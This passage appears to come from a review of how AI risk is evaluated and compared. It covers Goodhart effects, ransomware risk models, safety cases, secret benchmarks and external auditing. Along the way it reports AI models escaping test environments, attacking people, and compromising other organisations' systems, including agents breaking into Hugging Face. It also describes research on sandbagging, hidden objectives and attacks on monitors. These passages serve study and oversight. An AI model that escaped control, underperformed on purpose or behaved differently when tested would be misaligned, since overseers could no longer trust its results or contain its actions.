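| Any "insufficient" | Speculative |
| Mostly "caution" | Weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the finding |
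| Mostly "reasonable" | Highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on the finding |

No study was strong enough for a "highly plausible" judgement. Only one was strong enough for "highly implausible", and it concerned situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. The reviewers also judged each property on all its studies together. They rated six properties weakly plausible, including strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking (cheating to get a reward), and rated situational awareness weakly implausible. Evidence on self-copying was speculative because the two available studies disagreed.

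"Weakly plausible" describes the evidence and doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. The studies were weakest on realism, where none rated highly. Some of this is hard to fix, because nobody can responsibly release a system onto the internet to see whether it copies itself. The reviewers also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking demonstrations of danger over reassuring results.

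The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so its judgement on situational awareness is out of date for current models. METR found that recent models can tell alignment tests from capability tests, which is evidence against that judgement. Even for the older models, more generous scoring could have changed the judgement to "weakly plausible".

The July 2026 incident provided some of the missing realism, since Mythos 5 acted against real people on the real internet. It shows that a model can temporarily escape its testers' control. But Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete its assigned task, so the incident is much weaker evidence that models seek power or resist correction.

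### Safety scores that rise with capability

A model can also score better on a safety test just because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues combined models' results on ordinary benchmarks into one capability score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Many safety scores closely tracked the capability score, including those on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore present a general improvement in capability as progress in safety. On tests of hazardous knowledge, however, more capable models looked more dangerous.

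Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, the social bias test, also tends to rise with reasoning scores. But AISI's simulated challenges suggest that greater capability can also make conduct worse. Attack rates rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for Sol and 32% for Astra, and Järviniemi and colleagues think that growing capability might partly explain this. Astra's figure needs particular caution because in 89% of its runs the model said that its tool results were made up.

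The company can check for this by comparing B with other models of similar capability. Suppose that, across many models, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index goes with 1.2 extra points on a safety test. If B scores five points higher than A on the index and six points higher on the safety test, the safety gain is what the capability gain would predict. The safety gain may still benefit customers, because a model that understands questions better may give fewer harmful answers by mistake. But it is not evidence that the company's safety training has improved, or that B would behave well in situations where greater capability makes misconduct easier.

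### The measurement trap

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that such problems are built into the way people oversee AI. Once a measure becomes a target, people and systems adapt to it and it stops being a good measure, an effect the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975. Volkswagen, for example, wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI developer could do the same deliberately, but a model might also learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. Better tests would then help only temporarily, because developers and models would adapt to those too.

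A model can change its behaviour if it recognises a test, but its weights normally stay fixed until its developer trains it again. Gasser and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they say that models adapt while a test is under way. Test results influence later models mainly when developers train on similar tasks or choose between versions by their scores. A developer can slow the decline in tests' usefulness by keeping some of them out of both training and version selection, although models may still recognise them.

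Better tests can still be informative. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring emissions on the road, where the cars' software did not detect a test. In a post on the safety of long-running agents, OpenAI reports that it built tests from failures seen in real use, and that improving its system's results on them led to safer behaviour in production. OpenAI was judging its own work, but this kind of result would show that a test still measures something useful.

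Bad results can be informative even when good ones are not. If models tend to behave better when they recognise a test, a model that attacks anyway is a serious concern. However, Hsu and Arnesen found that some models behave worse in tests than in real use. AISI still advises treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated, because Mythos 5 described a real person that way.

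Gasser and colleagues agree that measurement is still useful, though unstable. They want regulators to check several measures against one another, investigate why a measure has stopped working, and let every major testing scheme expire on a set date unless someone shows that it is still valid. The company could apply this to its own tests by keeping a second set of staged jobs, based on recent incidents, that nobody uses for training or for choosing between versions. If B beat A on the usual tests but not on the second set, the company would have reason to doubt that B is safer.

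## Can test results be turned into an estimate of risk?

The company now has results from capability tests, trials with people and tests of conduct. None of them shows how much harm a model would cause. To estimate that, someone has to combine the results with facts about the outside world, such as how many criminals would use the model. A risk model does this by splitting the path from a system to a harm into steps and assigning a number to each.

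For computer crime, a simple version is

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts by each × share of attempts that get past the safeguards × chance of success with the system's help × harm per success.

Suppose 500 criminals each attempt four break-ins a year, and the safeguards deny the model's help in 90% of those attempts. If 5% of the remaining 200 attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected harm is $2 million a year. But if 2% of those 200 attempts would have succeeded without the model, four of the ten successful break-ins would have happened anyway. The model adds the other six, or $1.2 million in expected harm a year.

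Capability tests and trials with people help estimate the chance of success, and attempts to make a model break its rules help estimate how much gets past the safeguards. The other numbers have to come from other sources, such as police records.

### What nuclear engineers can count

Nuclear engineers have used such models since the 1970s. Suppose a reactor melts down only if two backup pumps both fail, and each fails one time in 100. Engineers can check that figure, because power stations use many similar pumps and record their failures. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But if a flood also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, the chance of a meltdown rises to about 11 in 10,000. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup generators at Fukushima, and three reactors melted down.

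The first large model of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Critics disputed its figures, and in January 1979 the Commission withdrew part of its endorsement. Two months later, a series of seemingly minor faults caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had found that such faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, so its account of how reactors fail was useful even while its estimates of total risk were in doubt. Commercial reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted, so engineers can also compare estimates of total risk with the operating record.

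AI has no comparable record. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why nuclear methods don't transfer easily. Engineers can list and limit the ways a reactor fails, but general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended surroundings and can fail in ways nobody has listed. Most AI risk models also assume that their factors are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at programming may help with several steps of an attack, much as one flood can disable two pumps. Checking for such links is laborious because even ten factors form 45 pairs.

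### A model of ransomware attacks

The most detailed public attempt comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In the one they describe most fully, groups of about ten criminals break into medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The researchers first estimated the yearly harm without AI, mainly from reports by governments and security firms:

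| Factor | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | Calculated from nine steps |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

The best estimates give 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of harm a year. Some of them depend on several assumptions. To estimate the number of groups at ten, the researchers started with about 700 ransomware crews and assumed that 200 were groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those attack medium-sized companies, 40% of these both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of the groups still left break in through a software flaw. As a check, they scaled up the groups' ransom income to cover all ransomware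 criminals and got $600 million a year, fairly close to a published estimate of $813 million. The check covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the harm in the model.

The 6.4% is the product of the success probabilities of nine steps, including getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%) and encrypting the data (80%). If AI made every step a tenth more likely to work, attacks would succeed about 2.4 times as often.

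To connect these factors to test results, Murray and colleagues chose the benchmarks Cybench, which consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The experts estimated what each factor would be if criminals had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess and the highest and lowest plausible values, discussed their reasons online, and then estimated again. This kind of structured survey is called a Delphi study.

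One kind of attack required 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers used people only for the ransomware model. For all nine, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. A computer then repeatedly drew a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplied them, which produced a range of totals. With the simulated experts, the ransomware model gave these figures for yearly harm:

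| AI available to the criminals | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best systems of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that can do every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the high figure is about 200 times the low one. The $103 million isn't comparable to the $102 million without AI, because the $102 million is a simple product of best estimates, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is higher. The human experts also expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

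Late-2025 AI raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute the lower estimates partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrow ranges those experts gave. Human experts were also inconsistent, and one gave the same estimate of a factor for every level of AI ability.

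*Scalable Delphi* (2026) offers some support for using simulated experts. Their estimates correlated with known benchmark results at 0.87 to 0.95 and broadly agreed with those of human panels. But predicting how an AI system will score on a test is different from predicting what criminals will do with it. Five simulated experts produced by one AI model may also share that model's mistakes.

Murray and colleagues assumed that criminals had unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders did not improve in response. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think their models can help people compare risks and set priorities. Even that use needs newer tests, because Cybench can hardly distinguish the leading systems from one another now that the best solve about 93% of it (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

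### Why a ratio can be firmer than a total

Suppose a risk model multiplies four independent factors, and we know each to within threefold either way. If the best estimate is ten criminal groups, for example, the true number could be anywhere from about three to 30. If all four estimates were threefold off in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 81, but this is unlikely because independent errors partly cancel. For a product of n such factors, the uncertainty is 3 raised to the power √n, so with four factors it is 3², or ninefold. If the model's best estimate is $100 million a year, the true figure could then be anywhere from about $11 million to $900 million.

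Now suppose the same criminals would use models A and B against the same victims, past equally strong safeguards. The models differ only in how often the attacks succeed. Testers estimate that attacks succeed four times as often with B, give or take a factor of three. B's risk is then between 1.3 and 12 times A's, regardless of how many criminals there are or how much harm each successful attack does. The company can conclude that B is more dangerous even though its estimate of each model's total risk could be off by a factor of nine or more.

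This works best when the same experts judge both models on the same tasks, because errors common to both estimates then cancel. If separate teams estimated A's and B's success rates, each to within a factor of 3, the ratio would be uncertain by a factor of about 4.7 (3 to the power √2).

The other factors also have to be the same for both models. If B is good enough for beginners to use, it may increase the number of attackers as well as their success rate. If the company published B's weights but kept A on its own servers, the safeguards would differ. Each difference adds uncertainty to the ratio.

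Some expert surveys are easiest to read as ratios. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* covers self-spreading software that destroys data, as NotPetya did in 2017. A small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters estimated how the risk would change if AI made it widely possible to write the rare exploits such worms need. Their median estimate of the chance of an attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

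### Setting a limit

A ratio does not show whether either model is too dangerous to release. Suppose the company's limit is $500 million a year and its best estimate for A is $100 million. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of nine, A's true figure could be as high as $900 million, which is over the limit. A's year of use without a serious incident is some evidence that its risk is tolerable, but the other model's risk could be up to 12 times as high, which may be too much.

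One way to set a limit is to compare the added harm with existing harm. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the current damage from cybercrime so that developers and governments can decide what increase from AI should prompt them to act, such as 10% or a doubling. Its estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a 10% rise could mean $10 billion to $100 billion a year.

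Anterola and colleagues used that figure to look for a limit that could apply to every developer. They multiplied the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, then adjusted for how freely people could use the model. Using their own rough guesses for most of the inputs, they estimated that offering a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview to the public would add about $67 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% of the level expected with public access. That limit would be 7.5% if existing cybercrime cost $100 billion, and 0.75% if it cost $1 trillion.

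The $1 billion figure comes from California's law on frontier AI, where it refers to a single incident, not a yearly total, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They tried the same method on biological weapons but found too little evidence to propose any number. Their lowest proposed limit for hacking does not depend on the dollar estimates. Under that limit, a model would need stronger safeguards once it completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, within a fixed amount of computing. Other testers could check that result far more easily than an estimate of worldwide harm.

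### Are these probabilities worth having?

The disagreement is sharpest over rare disasters. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained several stated abilities. Ten years without such an epidemic would hardly show which figure was right, because the chance of that is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one.

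The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against relying on such figures in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can predict an asteroid's path from physics. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction and no tested theory for predicting it, so they regard the probabilities as guesses that look more precise than they are. Forecasters who do well on ordinary questions may have no special skill at predicting events that have never happened.

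Vague definitions of harm also make risk estimates harder to interpret. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, respondents saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. Examples of catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths and losses above $100 billion. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 20% rise in one year would add about $100 billion in losses, which few people would consider as bad as a million deaths.

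However, a company that releases a model has already judged its risk acceptable, whether or not it writes down a number. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing the numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. In their study, some experts thought AI would bring in new ransomware groups. Others replied that the main obstacle to entering the ransomware business is trust, not skill, since the ransomware group LockBit had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners. A reader who finds the second argument more convincing can lower the number of groups and recalculate the total.

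Breaking a risk into steps can also hide disagreement, because experts may agree about every step but not about how the steps interact. For example, profitable attacks attract more attackers, while heavy losses push companies to improve their defences. If researchers ask only for the total risk, experts can allow for such reactions, but readers can't see how. Asking for estimates of both the steps and the total, then investigating any gap, would show whether the risk model had left out something important.

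In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) sympathizes with Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for firm evidence, despite disagreeing strongly with them about AI's dangers. Cotra compares science to a court, which excludes some evidence that may well be true so that everyone can trust its findings. Cotra thinks governments that relaxed this standard would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write good rules for AI. But meeting the standard can take a long time. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, about 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. There may not be that much time with AI, and newer tools can make evidence harder to collect. When METR repeated its trial with software developers using newer AI tools, the design broke down because some developers dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI.

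Cotra hopes scientists can agree on enough facts to support technical standards, even if that agreement is weaker than the consensus that smoking causes cancer. In a later essay, Cotra argues that developers and outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Scientists who don't profit from faster development could then judge the risk themselves, and readers could tell whether an investigation was careful or lenient toward the developer.

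Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies much less to the ransomware model, because police, insurers and security firms record attacks, ransoms and losses. Researchers can test such a model against data from later years, although the no-AI baseline will become harder to observe as more criminals use AI. They cannot check an estimate of extinction risk this way. A government could reasonably use the ransomware model to compare two systems while refusing to base policy on a single probability of extinction. But it should not treat the lack of a reliable probability as evidence of safety.

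### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required one for every offshore oil platform after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case starts with an overall claim, such as "releasing this model to the public will not cause a catastrophe", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support or undermine.

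*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument developers could make that an AI system is safe. They could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one, or that the system can be trusted not to cause one even if it could do so despite the controls. They could also rely on the judgement of another AI system that they have good reason to trust.

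Safety cases are poorly suited to comparison because each one is an argument that a particular system is safe enough. An engineer may certify two bridges for ten-tonne lorries without finding out which is stronger. Similarly, the company might argue that A is safe because it can't break into well-defended networks, and that B is safe because filters block harmful requests. Both arguments could be sound, but they rest on different evidence and leave different margins for error.

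Jackson and colleagues suggest using risk models as evidence within safety cases. If the cases for A and B both estimated yearly harm by the same method, a reader could compare the estimates. At present, readers often have little that is precise enough to compare. Cotra writes that developers' public claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to confirm or refute, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions.

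### What company safety ratings measure

Several organisations publish safety ratings that look like a ready-made comparison. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For the July 2025 edition, an expert panel graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek each an F. SaferAI rates companies mainly on how well they manage risk.

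These ratings mostly measure what a company does and discloses, such as whether it tests for dangerous abilities, publishes a safety policy and protects employees who report problems. They can help a buyer or an investor decide how far to trust a company, but they don't measure how much harm its models could cause. A careful company may have the most capable and potentially most dangerous model, while a careless company's model may be too weak to do much damage. If the company in the example published a better safety policy tomorrow, its grade could rise, but A and B would be as dangerous as before.

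## What research would close the gap, and who could check the results?

The company needs better tests to learn more about A and B themselves, and its customers and regulators need someone outside the company to check the results. Much of the necessary research copies methods that other fields already use for exams, laboratory instruments and aircraft. In early 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, asked for proposals to build harder tests of dangerous abilities, study testing methods and improve outsiders' access to models. It expected to give $200,000 to $5 million per project.

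### A bank of secret questions

An exam question that candidates have already seen is no longer a fair test. The College Board, which runs the SAT, an American university entrance exam, therefore keeps its current questions secret, but it publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for AI.

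AI testers need to keep their questions more secret than the College Board does, because students forget most of what they read in an exam. Someone who tests a commercial model over the internet sends every question to the developer's computers, where the developer could record it and later train on it. Truong and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from a programming contest but none of ten recent ones.

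A bank that could withstand this would hold many thousands of items written to a published specification. Before using an item, testers would estimate its difficulty by timing skilled people on it and trying it on models they run on their own machines. Each test would draw fresh items at random, and the testers would later retire and publish them. At the 1,000 items per test that Miller suggests, testing one ability every quarter would use up 4,000 items a year. Testers could produce that many short questions but not that many large agent tasks, since AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy alone.

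Parts of such a bank exist. ARC Prize keeps some of its games unpublished, and Open Philanthropy asked benchmark builders to hold back a representative private set and measure how differently models score on it than on the public set. To check for leaks, testers could give a new model some unpublished items that they had sent to its developer in an earlier test. If the model did no better on those than on fresh items of equal difficulty, the secrecy would be working.

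### Reference models

A new set of test items is never exactly as hard as the old one, so testers need a fixed standard for comparison. They could use reference models that nobody retrains or updates, much as national laboratories compared their weights with the metal cylinder near Paris that defined the kilogram until 2019.

Suppose ten reference models average 60% on last year's items and 50% on this year's, in the same test setup. The models haven't changed, so the new items must be harder. The models' odds of a correct answer have fallen from 1.5 to 1. If B gets 70% of the new items right, its odds are 2.33. Assuming the change in difficulty affects B's odds by the same factor, its odds on the old items would be 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5, or about 78% correct.

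Reference models would also help METR, whose latest tasks may be harder for their length than its earlier ones. Testing the same dozen fixed models on every task set would show whether hour-long tasks in one set are as hard as hour-long tasks in another. If a reference model's score changed while the tasks stayed the same, testers would know the fault was in their software, their AI judge or the computers running the model.

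Open-weight models are the easiest to keep, because anyone can store a copy. But they trail the best commercial models, and a model that fails nearly every item can't be used to calibrate the hardest ones. So developers would have to keep some old commercial models available to testers. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its released models, but this helps only if testers can still run them. The method would succeed if two editions of a test, written by different people, gave the same calibrated scores to models not used in the calibration.

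### Several laboratories, the same systems

Chemists learn how far to trust a measurement by sending the same material to many laboratories and comparing the answers. Suppose five laboratories tested A and B, each with its own prompts and software:

| Laboratory | A | B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 84% | 4 |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 5 |
| 3 | 83% | 85% | 2 |
| 4 | 77% | 82% | 5 |
| 5 | 76% | 80% | 4 |

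B outscores A in every laboratory, by an average of four points, with a 95% interval from about 2.5 to 5.5. Comparing laboratory 3's score for A with laboratory 2's score for B would instead make A look four points better. A's scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 points across laboratories, but B's lead has a standard deviation of only 1.2, because a setup that raises one model's score also raises the other's.

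The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has run joint tests since 2024. In the first, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages and whether it made things up when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method and in how the model had been optimised to run could affect the results. A second exercise tested safeguards in ten languages. Teams judged answers in their own languages, so a difference between, say, Japanese and French results could come from the model or from the judges. To tell which, two teams would have to grade the same answers. A third exercise tested agents.

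Such exercises would be most useful to buyers if they measured how much results typically differ between competent laboratories, and if that figure were published with each benchmark. If the differences shrank in later rounds, the methods would be improving.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports what Network members agreed about testing around a 2025 meeting in San Diego. Testers should decide in advance what a test is for and whether that calls for measuring best-case or typical performance. They should also check transcripts for errors, state uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Members and AI companies left open whether tests should start from a risk model, which measurements deserve scarce money and staff, how flexible report templates should be and how to test whole systems as well as models. They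 also left open what information testers should share, so other teams may not get what they need to repeat the tests.

### Planting abilities for testers to find

Airports check their security staff by sending people through with fake weapons. AI researchers can do something similar by training a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Testers who don't know the password try to bring out the hidden ability, and the researchers can measure how much of it the testers missed.

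One such study, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), found that a little retraining on good examples often restores the hidden ability. Testers who can't retrain a model are less able to uncover what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and AISI researchers and others tried to identify which ones did. They couldn't tell from the models' answers alone, because the underperforming models convincingly imitated a weaker one. Retraining on a single correct example restored those models' full performance, but it also improved some models that weren't underperforming on purpose.

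Access also made a difference in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

A routine version might send each evaluator 20 models, ten of them with a planted ability. If an evaluator found nine of the ten, the Wilson interval for their detection rate would run from about 60% to 98%. False alarms among the other ten models would matter too, because an evaluator who flagged every model would find all the planted abilities. Before relying on a finding that B lacks a dangerous ability, the company could check how often the same evaluator finds such abilities when they are present. Even a high detection rate wouldn't prove that B lacks the ability,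 because an ability that researchers have hidden by training may be easier or harder to find than one that nobody has noticed.

Open Philanthropy also asked for plans to offer bounties to people who beat the scores companies report. These bounties are another way to find abilities that a company's own testers missed.

### Predictions and incident rates

To learn whether tests predict what happens after release, the company could register predictions before releasing B. It might estimate an 80% chance that B will delete customers' files without permission less than once per 100,000 jobs in its first three months. An outside body would hold the predictions and publish how they turned out.

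A common way to score a prediction is to square the difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 80% prediction would score 0.04 if it came true and 0.64 if it didn't, while predicting 50% every time scores 0.25. The company's tests would be useful if its predictions scored better than a simple rule such as "B will behave as A did". Developers would have to pool their records, because it takes about 84 independent predictions made at 70% to estimate, with a standard error of five percentage points, how often such predictions come true.

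Some predictions have already been checked against results. Parry and colleagues collected forecasts of Active Site's laboratory trial, and the results showed that experts had overestimated the beginners. OpenAI can compare the rates it gets from simulated conversations with those it sees after release. But a company that predicts serious harm will probably act to prevent it, and its prediction will then look wrong. Forecasters should therefore state which safeguards they assume will be in place.

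Checking them requires counts of both incidents and use. Public incident databases rely largely on news reports, which seldom include how much people used a system. Suppose system A caused 30 incidents in 60 million jobs and system B caused 12 in 4 million. A caused more incidents, but its rate is 0.5 per million jobs and B's is 3. Allowing for chance, A's true rate is probably below 0.8 per million and B's above 1.5.

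Airlines can count accidents per million flights because flights are fairly similar. An AI agent's job may take a second or a week, so AI companies would also have to count hours or actions and separate different kinds of work. A company that searches its records more carefully will find more incidents, but outsiders could correct for that by reading a random sample of each company's records. The method would succeed if two teams reading the same records counted nearly the same incidents, and if past rates helped predict later ones.

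At present outsiders mostly learn what companies choose to tell them. In summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In the *Science* editorial *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this. But nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened, and Holz argues that the most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify. The Max-Planck-Gesellschaft's German page *Wer prüft, was KI wirklich kann?* calls for independent verification.

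### Who gets to look inside

Outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time to test a model, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define that term.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this could not have caught incidents such as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which a test of the model alone can't show. Apollo Research has an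 interest in the paper's conclusion because it has been preparing to work inside AI developers.

Two developers opened their doors further in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access for METR in October, and OpenAI announced its own arrangements in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
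| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Limits on publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The METR team at Anthropic has company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses the lack of a veto. METR also works with OpenAI, so it could give both companies' unreleased models the same tests if its agreements allow that. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

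Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. This sets a deadline for a voluntary promise the companies made to the White House in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

The problems auditors can find depend on what they are hired to do. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine the developer's own work and may rerun its tests, from robustness assessments, in which outsiders apply their own methods. Rerunning the company's test would reveal a misreported score for B, but would probably miss any ability that the test had missed the first time.

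### Why access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure that this access produces useful results. Access gives an evaluator the chance to learn something, but the public gains evidence only if the evaluator asks a definite question, uses a sound method and can show others the result. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

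METR's work at Anthropic shows what insiders can contribute. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) judged that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

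Outsiders have little means of checking such judgements. Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment of its research, though METR could still state its main conclusions freely and list important kinds of evidence that it could not discuss. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team might therefore have interpreted it differently, but readers have only METR's assessment and cannot tell how much other teams' assessments would vary.

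Cotra worries that talk of auditing and verifying companies' safety claims is premature while those claims are still so vague. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with accounting rules, but an AI auditor hired this December will find few comparable rules. That is a good reason not to treat an auditor's approval as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to keep auditors out, because people who see the internal data are well placed to work out what the rules should be.

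Evaluators' independence is another difficulty. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, but it still chooses them. A Fortune article (2026) argues for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would set up licensed verification organisations so that companies no longer check their own work. Governments could test the systems instead. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, though a Tech Policy Press article argues that its tests are not independent of industry influence.

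### Secret tests and open ones

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Withholding information might make the world safer by slowing rivals down, but it would also benefit Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or for commercial advantage. The worry about leaks is reasonable, and METR has itself reported two security incidents in 2026.

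Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need to protect their unpublished test items just as developers need to protect their models. Companies have a strong incentive to game a known test. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), they reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI.

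Secrecy can also encourage broader improvement. Truong and colleagues describe an economic model in which an employer will reward one of two mixes of tasks but doesn't reveal which, so a cautious worker puts effort into all the tasks. Likewise, a developer that doesn't know which abilities will count most has a reason to improve them all.

But when a test is secret, readers have to trust the tester. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its engineers could read the tasks and the hidden tests. In a fully secret benchmark, similar faults might go unnoticed for years. Some competitors may also have access to a test that is kept from the public. Open Philanthropy notes that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, when OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25% of them. Leading models had scored below 2% when the benchmark first appeared.

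A US federal framework for evaluating new models hides more than the test items. The Cato Institute (2026) complains that the public will not learn the framework's criteria, which companies it covers or who its "trusted partners" are. In September the government released 132 pages of records after a request from the group Protect Democracy, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, considers the framework only "very partly" revealed. Hiding the evaluators' identities does not stop a model from memorising test questions. Taylor (2026), who set up the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, wants benchmarks to be public and interpretable in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*.

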